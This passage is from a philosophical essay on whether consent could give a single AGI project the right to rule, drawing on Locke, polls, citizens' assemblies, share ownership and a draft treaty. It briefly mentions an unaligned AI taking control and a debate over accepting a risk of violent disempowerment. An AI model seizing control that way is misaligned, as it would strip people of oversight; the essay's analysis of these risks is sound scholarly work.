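# Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent as grounds for a single AGI project's authority

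## What a single AGI project would claim, and what consent would have to supply

Consent theory is the view that a ruler has a right to rule only people who have agreed to its rule. Philosophers developed it to judge kings and states. Writers on artificial intelligence have since described another possible ruler, a single AGI project, meaning one organisation, company, state or coalition with an effective monopoly on building the most capable AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do, and more cheaply. A project that alone possessed such systems could hold power over everyone on Earth, most of whom would never have agreed to it. Whether consent could give the project a right to that power depends on what the project would claim and what consent can do.

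### How a project could become a government

*AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for taking the question seriously. It describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, whatever its formal title.

The argument starts from a decision that every developer has to make. Even if engineers can solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals its makers intend, somebody must still choose the goals. They must also write them into a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and proposed changes. By default, then, the project controls how its AGI and later systems behave.

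AGI then sets off an intelligence explosion, speeding up AI research so much that it soon yields superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Unless others acted quickly, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world. Forethought's examples of what it could do include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very rapidly, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and keeping anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then decide what happens next, including whether to give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders.

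Any of these steps could fail. The project may fail to align its AI, which would then end up in control instead of the board. Progress may be slow, stop early, or depend on outsiders who can withhold their help. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely type of project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far greater force and can monitor and seize it. Rival states could check one government's project by threatening war or by cutting off components for making semiconductors. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain and leave fewer hostile states outside. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and its list of capabilities as speculative. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that present evidence cannot rule out one fast,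 sustained and concentrated enough to produce a world government.

As of December 2026, several rival companies are pursuing AGI, including OpenAI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that this is OpenAI's stated mission. No single project has a monopoly, and no treaty places the work under a common authority.

The argument's first step nonetheless has a counterpart today, because AI companies already write the documents that govern their models. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes a few private firms as effectively writing a new constitution for American life without input from citizens. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article on Anthropic's constitution for its AI, credits the document with real philosophical engagement but objects that voluntary principles last only until they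 become inconvenient. Its example is OpenAI, which spent two years calling advertising incompatible with trustworthy AI and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. A board that can amend its own rules can likewise abandon a promise to hand power back.

The problem also arises without world domination. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the effects of merging Western AGI development into one project. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. The project would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and it would work more closely with the US government. Designers could add market mechanisms and checks and balances, but these policies would be easier to remove than pressure from real competitors. The note's best guess, described there as very uncertain,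 is that centralising would do more harm than good.

### Power, authority and good results

Suppose a single project cures malaria and most cancers, gives the cures away, and forbids everyone else to do research on advanced AI. It monitors the world's chips and shuts down any laboratory that disobeys.

In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosopher's account of how people use AI to rule others, Lazar (2024) defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect that person's interests, options, beliefs and desires when the person cannot do the same in return. This power grows with how deeply it affects people, how much of their lives it reaches, and how many people one agent can affect. By any of these measures, a single AGI project would have more power than any government has had.

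Authority is a right to rule, or a moral power to make decisions that bind others. Suppose the project orders a researcher in Nairobi to stop work. She may stop because she fears for her laboratory, or because she thinks her experiments are dangerous, which gave her a reason to stop before the order came. The project has authority over her only if the order itself gives her a duty to stop, whatever she thinks of its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* entry calls such a duty content-independent. On the most demanding conception the entry describes, she also owes this duty to the project, and it displaces her other reasons instead of being weighed against them.

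The project could instead claim only that it is morally justified in coercing people, without claiming that they have a duty to obey. An army that occupies a territory after a just war may have this kind of justification, although the inhabitants owe it no obedience and may do nothing wrong in trying to escape. If the project defended its research ban in the same way, the researcher in Nairobi would have no duty to the project, and the ban itself would give her no reason to comply except the penalty.

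A project that cured cancer would not thereby gain the right to rule, just as a hospital that saves a patient's life gains no right to tell her where to work. Legitimacy is the standing of a ruler who holds power rightfully, which is different from using power well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a state can impose a just order and still be illegitimate because of how it imposes it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule. The project would probably enjoy a good deal of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but the belief could be widespread and still mistaken.

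The project would need some basis for its right to forbid, and Seth Lazar has raised a similar question about the companies now building AI. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) argues that anyone who governs others must justify what they use their power for, how they exercise it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, often reaches reasonable decisions by impeccable procedures. In Lazar's view, it still lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. AI companies that advertise their success at aligning models with human values likewise tell the public what their power is for but not why they should hold it. Lazar allows that a grave emergency may temporarily override this objection.

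Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply the point to the decision to build AGI at all. They say a few people at even fewer companies are making a choice that will profoundly affect everyone. They argue that a board of directors cannot adequately represent everyone affected, and that asking the public for input falls short of democratic control because whoever invites the input also sets the agenda.

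Lazar himself argues that authority must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. This is close to consent theory, but a majority can authorise a government on behalf of a community even when a large minority votes against it, whereas a consent theorist asks whether each person the government would bind has consented. The difference matters for Forethought's reasoning about who should run a project. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because a coalition is more feasible and partly because it would achieve most of the gain in representation, measured in orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This comparison has some merit as a measure of how many moral outlooks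 have a voice, but it is misleading as a measure of consent, because the last order of magnitude contains most of the people on Earth, and they would not have been asked.

### How consent changes what others may do

In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered a New York hospital with a stomach complaint, and the physicians found a lump. By her account she agreed to an examination under ether and told them that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, surgeons removed a tumour. Gangrene followed, and she lost several fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but the appeal judges had to take it as true, and in the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) they held that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent "commits an assault". (She still lost her case, because she had sued the hospital and the surgeons were not its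 servants.)

Consent can determine whether an incision is treatment or assault, even when the same person makes it for the same medical purpose. Hurd, in *The Logic of Consent*, gives the more everyday examples of consent turning a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game. The political philosopher A. John Simmons defined consent in 1976 as giving another person a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act, in a passage quoted in the teaching notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*.

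The surgery example covers only half of what a single AGI project would need consent to do. Schloendorff's consent would have lifted the surgeons' duty not to cut her and left her own duties unchanged. A project that bans rival research would place a new duty on other people. Consent can also create duties, as promises and contracts show. Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, notes that people can, by an act of will, both remove barriers to others' actions and create obstacles to others' liberty. But agreeing to obey someone's future orders without knowing what they will be is a much larger undertaking than agreeing to one operation.

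Philosophers and lawyers word the requirements of valid consent in various ways. Five conditions cover what a project would have to show.

1. The person knows what is at stake. For a project, people would need to understand at least in outline what superintelligence would enable it to do to them.
2. The person has a reasonable alternative to agreeing. A patient who signs a form at gunpoint has authorised nothing.
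3. The person performs an act that counts as agreeing. Schloendorff let a nurse prepare her for surgery, having been told that an examination required the same preparation, and this was no agreement to an operation.
4. Whoever agrees has standing to agree for those affected. Schloendorff could speak for her own body and her neighbour could not; a head of government who signs on behalf of millions claims a standing that needs its own defence.
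5. The person agrees to this power and not some other. An examination is not an operation, and a country that welcomes a project's medicines has not thereby accepted its ban on research.

If any of these conditions is entirely unmet, the consent gives no permission. But knowledge and alternatives come in degrees. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding everything about it, and it seems reasonable to require more knowledge and better alternatives when the stakes are higher and the decision is harder to undo. A project with a decisive advantage would be asking people to consent to the largest and least reversible transfer of power in history, so its claim to have their consent would be much weaker if they knew little about what they were accepting or had only a poor alternative.

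The New York court allowed an exception for emergencies, where the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has to operate before anyone can ask her. Defenders of a single project might invoke the same exception, arguing that the danger from uncontrolled AI leaves no time to consult eight billion people. But the exception covers only patients who cannot answer and operations that cannot wait. It does not apply if the patient has already refused, and it does not let the surgeon go on making her decisions after she wakes. At most, then, an emergency would permit a project to act against an imminent danger until it could ask people.

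### Locke's argument from natural freedom

None of this yet shows that a ruler needs consent. The classic argument that it does comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. People are naturally free, according to Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government*, to order their actions "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man". With its steps separated, the argument runs:

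1. By nature all adults are equally free, and none of them stands under another's command.
2. Political authority places people under another's command, since it includes a right to issue orders that they have a duty to follow.
3. To place a free adult under another's command without her agreement violates her equal freedom.
4. Therefore nobody has political authority over an adult who has not consented to it.

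Locke based the equality in the opening premise on the fact that people belong to the same species and have the same faculties. That premise still holds for a superintelligence project under human control, which is the kind Forethought describes. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance have always presupposed rough cognitive comparability between rulers and ruled, and that an AI that far outstripped everyone would break this presupposition. But as long as a board directs the AI, the claim to rule belongs to the board. Its members have the same faculties as the researcher in Nairobi, and owning a more capable machine does not give them a higher natural rank.

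The best-known objection to the argument draws on Locke himself. In section 123 of the *Second Treatise*, he explains that free people would want a government because, without one, their enjoyment of their rights is "very uncertain, and constantly exposed to the invasion of others". If political authority makes freedom secure, it is odd to reject authority for the sake of freedom. Instrumentalists, who judge an authority by how well it helps people do what they already ought to do, conclude that people should obey a reasonably just government whether or not they agreed to it. Applied to AGI, the reasoning would be that unrestrained rivals might release an engineered plague or install a dictator, and that a ban on rival research, by preventing both, protects the freedom of even those who never accepted it.

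The standard form of instrumentalism is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis. It holds that one party normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by relying on her own judgement. A project with superintelligent advice could pass this test on many technical questions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority points out that Raz's thesis supports only a piecemeal duty, limited to the people and commands for which obedience works better, and establishes no fundamental right to rule. The researcher in Nairobi might have a duty to follow the project's rules on handling pathogens but no duty to accept its decisions about who owns the resources of space.

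Defenders of natural rights have a more basic reply, which is that rights are side constraints. Such constraints limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good ends, including the protection of rights. Violating one person's right to prevent more violations elsewhere treats rights as a quantity to maximise. The surgeons would have wronged Schloendorff even if the operation had spared her years of illness and so left her freer than before.

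Simmons adds that a duty to support justice does not require supporting it through one particular body. Amnesty International does valuable work for human rights, but it has no right to bill people who never joined. Someone with a duty to help can fulfil it elsewhere. Instrumentalists answer that governments differ from charities because justice between neighbours requires everyone to follow the same rules about property, contracts and crime, even though many sets of rules would work. A person who ignores local law and donates abroad instead has therefore still treated her neighbours unjustly.

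Much therefore depends on whether safe AI needs a sole developer in the way that property needs a common law. Safe AI may well need common rules, but it is a further claim that those rules must come from a project which also holds the monopoly. Forethought gives reasons to doubt that claim: governments could regulate several developers to temper the race between them, and competitors have some incentive to scrutinise one another's systems. A project that has banned every rival also cannot cite the absence of rivals as the reason people must obey it. The instrumentalist objection is better at defending common safety limits, which a project might enforce without anyone's express consent, than at defending one organisation's open-ended right to decide the future.

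### Necessary and sufficient consent

Locke argues that consent is necessary for a right to rule, which leaves open whether it is also sufficient. Most consent theorists deny that it is, and many require a government to be at least minimally just as well. Locke thought an authority that disregards natural law, the moral law that binds everyone even without a government, is illegitimate whatever its subjects have agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legitimacy, some readers go further and take Locke to treat missing consent only as a sign of illegitimacy. On this reading, the real test is whether the ruler respects natural law.

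On this view, even a unanimous vote of humanity would not entitle a single AGI project to enslave a minority, and a project with excellent safety rules and generous benefits might still have no right to forbid anything. The view also invites the complaint that no existing state meets consent theory's standard. A project's defenders could appeal to three forms of consent. Actual consent is agreement that people or their representatives give by an act meant to express it, such as a vote, a signature, or a state's ratification of Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project. Tacit consent is agreement that people really give but show by conduct or silence, as residents supposedly do by staying in a country. Hypothetical consent is agreement that nobody has given but that people would give under stated conditions, for example if they were fully informed or did not know what place they would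 have in society.

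## Asking people directly: referendums, polls and citizens' assemblies

A project seeking actual consent in its strongest form would ask every person on Earth whether they accepted its rule. If 99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people said yes, about 82 million would still not have agreed, roughly the population of Germany. Counting only adults, the number would be more than 50 million. If Locke is right that nobody comes under another's command without their own agreement, none of these people would owe the project obedience, however many others had accepted it.

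The vote would still give the project a right over each person who knowingly said yes. Many associations need nothing more. A tennis club, for example, makes rules only for the people who join. But a single AGI project keeps its monopoly only if its ban on rival research covers everyone. Those voting no would probably include many of the people who want to build rival systems, and exempting them would end the monopoly.

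### Locke's case for majority rule

Locke did not expect large groups to agree unanimously. In sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he explains how a majority can nonetheless bind a minority:

1. Nobody can come under political power without their own consent.
2. Any number of people may agree to form one community, because their agreement leaves everyone outside it as free as before.
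3. A community has to act as one body, which it cannot do if every member keeps a veto.
4. People who join a community therefore agree to let its majority decide, unless they expressly settle on a larger share.
5. So the majority's decisions bind every member, including those who voted against them.

Locke defends the third step by arguing that a state that needed unanimity would not survive its first day, because illness and business keep some people away from any assembly and those who attend disagree. He adds in section 97 that a promise to join would mean nothing if each member stayed as free as before.

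On this account, a majority's authority comes only from an earlier agreement that every member made. An outvoted citizen has to obey because she accepted a procedure that she knew might go against her.

The fourth step is open to doubt. A community needs some rule for making decisions, but people who expected to be in a permanent minority might reasonably insist on a two-thirds rule or on rights that no vote could remove. The *Second Treatise of Government* allows this only if the founders explicitly say so.

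Even if the argument works for a state, it fails for humanity, because people have never taken the second step of agreeing with one another to form a single worldwide community. The members of the United Nations are states, and whether governments can agree on their people's behalf is a separate question. The organisers of a world referendum would have no earlier agreement to rely on. Somebody would have to decide who could vote, how to word the question and what share of the vote was enough, and a preliminary referendum on those rules would raise the same problem. About three in five people live in Asia, so a simple majority of humanity could approve a project without any votes from other continents. An outvoted Peruvian could fairly object that she had never agreed to let that majority decide for her.

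Locke thought that any number of people could freely unite because it "injures not the freedom of the rest". That reason also doesn't apply here, because a majority that set up a worldwide research ban would make the rest less free.

People whom a decision puts at risk have a strong claim to a say in it. This lends some support to the reply that people who face the same danger already form a community, whether or not they agreed to. But consent is then no longer the basis of the community. Anyone who accepts this reply should defend a world majority on grounds of fairness or equality, as democratic theorists do, rather than claim that the 82 million who voted no had consented.

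### The demand for public buy-in

The best-known call for public agreement to superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025) reported on it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The letter has drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

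The buy-in condition gives the public a veto, because without buy-in the prohibition stays, whatever scientists conclude about safety. If both conditions were met, governments could lift the prohibition and let developers build superintelligence, but this would not give any developer a right to rule anyone. The letter does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is strong enough, or who would measure it. According to the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, Dean Ball and other critics complained that the signatories had not explained how a moratorium would work, while Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but any government that adopted the condition as law would have to fill in those details.

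The institute released a survey alongside the letter. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). It first described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and told them that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Of the respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop such systems, and another 34% would allow development only after confirmation that people could control the systems and make them safe. The pollsters classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", meaning content with development through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

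The institute's leaders have drawn larger conclusions from these figures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch announcement, quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre as saying that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and that the institute had, although its survey covered only 2,000 people in one country. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, says in the same announcement that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. In the survey, 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95% included people who would leave the matter to ordinary business and people with no settled view. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results a "clear mandate".

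A sponsor that wants a prohibition has an interest in results like these, but that does not make them false. Quinnipiac University, which was not campaigning for the letter, also found Americans uneasy about AI. In its March 2026 poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).

Another Future of Life Institute survey, *New Poll* (2026), was published in March and covered 1,004 likely US voters. Of these, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. A question more relevant to a single AGI project asked voters to choose between two opposing statements. Preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly was chosen by 69%, while 16% chose the view that concentration is natural and that policy should not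 punish size. This is some evidence that American voters would dislike a monopoly project. But the first statement combined two aims, so voters who would accept a monopoly that shared its benefits could not say so.

The options a poll offers can reverse its result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Both results come from the same voters on the same two days, so a campaigner could truthfully report either that the public wants a ban or that it rejects one. A project that asked people to choose between its own rule and an uncontrolled race would probably do well, but it would learn little about what they thought of a regulated industry with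 several developers.

### What people outside America think

Surveys in several countries find more favourable views of AI, partly because their questions are much broader. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey, which included a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They grouped respondents by their other values, and the share with a favourable view ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer. In a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026).

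People can think AI is good for humanity and still object to one organisation controlling it, so neither result supports a single project. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is closer to the question of who should hold power, because it reports whether people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. But trusting a government to regulate an industry is a much weaker commitment than accepting a sole developer's authority.

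The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covers 21 countries and, according to the agency, represents 63% of the world's population. This may be correct in the statistical sense that the sample's answers resemble those the whole population would give. But the people sampled do not represent that population in the way a lawyer represents a client who has authorised her to act, because nobody in the 21 countries authorised them to agree to anything on anyone else's behalf.

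### Why a poll answer authorises nothing

A homeowner who tells a pollster she would sell her house for £300,000 has not sold it, even if she means what she says and the price is fair. To sell it, she must do something she and the buyer both understand as transferring it. People who answer a survey give researchers information. If they thought their answers would hand over power, many would want to know more first, and some would refuse to answer.

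Sampling also leaves most people unasked. A statistician can use 2,000 answers to estimate what the rest of the country thinks, usually to within a few percentage points, but an estimate that a particular person would probably agree is not that person's agreement. Mary Schloendorff's surgeons could not have replaced her consent with a survey showing that most patients want their tumours removed.

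Polls are better at refuting a claim of consent than at establishing one. If a project claimed, without a vote, that the American people had accepted its rule, the surveys of 2025 and 2026 would be good evidence that the claim was false. A poll in the project's favour would remove that objection, but it would not itself be an act of consent.

A referendum would provide the act that actual consent requires, because people who vote know that their votes count towards a decision. It would not by itself meet the other conditions of valid consent. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and only 24% got at least 12 of 16 items right. Superintelligence is harder to understand than present systems, and voters would have to judge what one organisation might do with it. They would also need an acceptable alternative to voting yes and a question precise enough to show what powers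 they were granting. For example, approval of "a safe international AI project" would not cover that project's later decision about who owns the Moon.

### A hundred people chosen by lot

When a whole population cannot study a question, a small part of it might do so for the rest. Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt debated a version of this idea on 21 June 2025, in the comments under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett's forum post of 6 December 2024 about legal rights for AI systems. Greenblatt wrote that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for AI's potential benefits, though he doubted that they had. Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals but becomes less coherent for a whole society. He pointed out that society had never consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution, and he preferred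 to judge such changes by their costs and benefits.

Barnett is right that humanity is not an agent that can say yes, which is also why Locke's argument fails at the global level. But billions of individuals can each agree or refuse, and their answers are meaningful even if asking them is difficult. The comparison with agriculture is also weak, because farming spread over thousands of years through the choices of countless people, none of whom could have asked the world's permission or used farming to rule it. An AGI project has a board that makes decisions and can put them to others. Where the industrial age did involve identifiable decisions, complaints about consent made sense. English villagers who lost their common land through Acts of Parliament knew who had decided this and that nobody had asked them.

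Barnett's weighing of harms and benefits also wouldn't settle who has authority. The benefits of industry may have far outweighed its harms, but that didn't give any manufacturer a right to command everyone else.

On 22 June Greenblatt asked Barnett to imagine 100 randomly chosen literate English speakers who spend several months reading and talking to experts, then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment to accept for faster AI development. Greenblatt asked whether Barnett would change his mind if this panel strongly opposed his view. Barnett replied on 30 June that he probably would not. He argued that people think about large policy questions quite differently from how they think about their own lives, so the panel would reveal little about its members' personal preferences. He also thought a few months was too short, saying that we trust people with doctorates to design vaccine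 policy over people who have read about vaccines online for a few months. He guessed that the panel would defer to experts and recommend roughly the current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation.

The vaccine comparison supports only part of his case. Experts can estimate how likely a vaccine is to cause harm, and a lay panel should listen to them. But how much risk a person should accept for a given benefit is not a purely technical question, and a patient who has heard the doctor's estimate may still decline the injection. Greenblatt's panel would also be deciding how much risk to accept, so lacking doctorates does not disqualify its members.

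The panel seems worth having as a check on what informed people would think, which is how Greenblatt used it. It is much less promising as a source of consent, because the rest of humanity never appointed its members. It could also include no objectors at all. If 1% of people reject a project, as the 82 million objectors do in the earlier example, the chance that a random panel of 100 includes none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A close vote would be uninformative too, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Greenblatt limited the panel to English speakers for simplicity, but a real panel with that limit would leave out most of the world.

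Some writers do want panels to give consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected citizens decide on behalf of a population how its data is used. Within a country, this could work if a legislature with authority over the matter delegated the decision to the assembly. The assembly's power would then come from the legislature, and random selection would determine who exercised it. But no body has the authority over all of humanity needed to delegate the decision about superintelligence.

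### What actual assemblies have done

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to weigh evidence and make recommendations. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 assemblies and related forums worldwide. It cites growing evidence that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned proposals, but says they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland, using 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. According to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 residents agreed on 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. This is good evidence that randomly chosen people can reach concrete conclusions about AI. However, the centre offers the proposals as guidance to policymakers, and advice about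 privacy and human control falls far short of a decision to accept one developer's rule.

Organisers have also shown that a worldwide lottery is possible. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes an algorithm that picked random points on a world map, giving everyone a nearly equal chance of selection, subject to quotas for countries and regions. Local partners then looked for possible participants, and a second lottery chose 105 members to deliberate on food and climate. They were scheduled to meet online for 42 hours over 14 sessions, from January to March 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders.

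Nothing comparable has happened yet on AI. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* sets a target of more than 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries, but the first trial involved 70 students. In March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), campaigners were still designing a citizens' track for the United Nations dialogue on AI. Even 10,000 participants would be about one in every 820,000 people worldwide.

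Assemblies depend heavily on whoever runs them, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies as their main weakness. Sponsors and organising committees choose the experts and set the priorities, and members have so far struggled to redefine the questions they receive. If an AGI project paid for an assembly on its own authority, it could ask how to distribute the benefits of its monopoly without asking whether it should have one. The paper also credits assemblies with turning their members into a real group that takes responsibility for its proposals. This group resembles the community Locke had in mind, but it includes only the people who took part.

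### Buying shares in the project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. Large numbers of people would expressly join by buying shares, though Bostrom does not claim that buying a share means consenting to the company's rule. In the single-company version, governments might help "AGI Corp" gain a large lead, for instance by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips. The company would still have to obey the laws of its host country. Bostrom recommends the model because it is practical and relatively inclusive.

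A share purchase has attractions as a form of consent. The buyer acts deliberately, can read the company's charter first, and joins a body whose rules let a majority of votes bind her. Unlike the members of humanity as a whole, every direct shareholder has chosen to join, so those who are outvoted cannot complain that they never accepted the voting rule.

Votes, however, are allocated by share, not by person. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy class A shares, while the other classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Class C shares could go to founders and other key parties. A million people with one class A share each would lose a vote to the holders of 1,001 class C shares. A limit on each country's holding, which Bostrom suggests might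 be 20%, would prevent one country from buying the company but would not give a vote to people who cannot afford a share.

Bostrom concedes that populations in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, and asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the model with a project the US government owns, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. This is a reasonable argument that open investment would spread ownership more widely. It shows less about control, because the estimate measures the value of people's shares and doesn't account for some shares carrying 1,000 times as many votes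 as others.

He also suggests that sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. These organisations might use the votes well, but they would be the ones choosing to buy. A pension fund likewise makes that choice for a worker when it holds the company as part of an index. She may not know that she has a stake, and a fund manager would normally cast the votes.

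People who invest directly in an AGI project consent to less than the project would need in order to rule them. Someone who buys shares in a water company agrees to risk her money under its charter, but takes on no duty to obey its directors if they tell her where to live. The same would be true of an investor in AGI Corp unless the terms of sale expressly required her to accept the company's rule, and far fewer people might buy shares on those terms. Some investors would also be buying under pressure. A translator who thinks the company should not exist might still invest her savings in it because she expects to lose her job to it and would rather own a small part of it than nothing.

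## Ratification by states on behalf of their people

Asking eight billion people for their agreement is close to impossible, but asking fewer than 200 governments is routine. States ratify treaties on trade, weapons and the climate without collecting their citizens' signatures. If a treaty set up a single AGI project, the project's defenders could claim actual consent without holding a world referendum. Their argument would have four steps:

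1. A state freely ratified the treaty.
2. The state may speak for its people.
3. Its mandate from them covers the transfer of power that the treaty makes.
4. Therefore the project's decisions bind its people.

Whether a state ratified freely depends mostly on how other states treated it. Speaking for a people and holding a mandate from them raise problems even for a rich democracy that nobody pressured. These two requirements are also separate, because a state may speak for its people on some matters without a mandate on others, just as a solicitor may represent a client in her divorce without having authority to sell her car.

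### The draft treaty's members and votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) ends with a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to give readers something concrete to criticise, which makes the draft a good test case.

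The treaty has nine founding members. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive information as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Members pay for the project, which hires one or more companies to build AGI. They also promise not to train any AI model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approves and oversees the training.

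A country's votes depend on its share of the project's equity, which Forethought divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to later members and investors | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US can carry any of them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include choosing the company, limiting what goes into the AI's constitution, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amending the treaty. The other holders together have 48%, so the US can block any major decision. In its summary of the series, Forethought acknowledges that other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions, while the US runs the project from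 day to day.

It is less clear whether the other founders could stop the US. In the proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block it. But in the treaty text, Forethought mentions only vote share. This matters because parliaments would ratify the treaty, not the essay that comes with it. The proposal also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres and splits the encrypted model weights among the founders. Neither safeguard is in the treaty text.

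On vote share alone, the US would normally need about 15 more percentage points to reach two-thirds, which is almost exactly what the other eight founders hold. But if private investors, who have no votes, bought the whole 23% on sale, and the project counted votes only among the remaining 77%, the US would hold 52/77, or 67.5%. That is just above the two-thirds bar, so the US could take every major decision alone. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the US share would rise to 52/67, or 77.6%. These calculations rest on an ambiguous text, and Forethought is very unlikely to want either result, since one of its aims is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. One more sentence in the treaty would prevent both. Without it, a parliament that ratified the draft would not know whether it was joining a coalition or an American project with foreign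 investors.

The founders also represent only a little over 9% of the world's people. Their populations total about 770 million, based on Worldometer's 2026 figures for the US (349 million) and Japan (122 million) in *most populous countries* and United Nations estimates for the other seven. The United Nations' world total is 8.3 billion (INED, *All countries*). The US has 4.2% of the world's people and 52% of the equity. India has nearly 18% of the people and, if every country stayed in good standing, would get about 1% of the equity without buying any. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give several countries some control over AGI.

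### Three ways to ratify

Suppose three countries ratify the treaty on the same day. In the first, a general who seized power signs it alone. In the second, parliament approves it by 301 votes to 299. In the third, voters approve it in a referendum by 60% to 40%.

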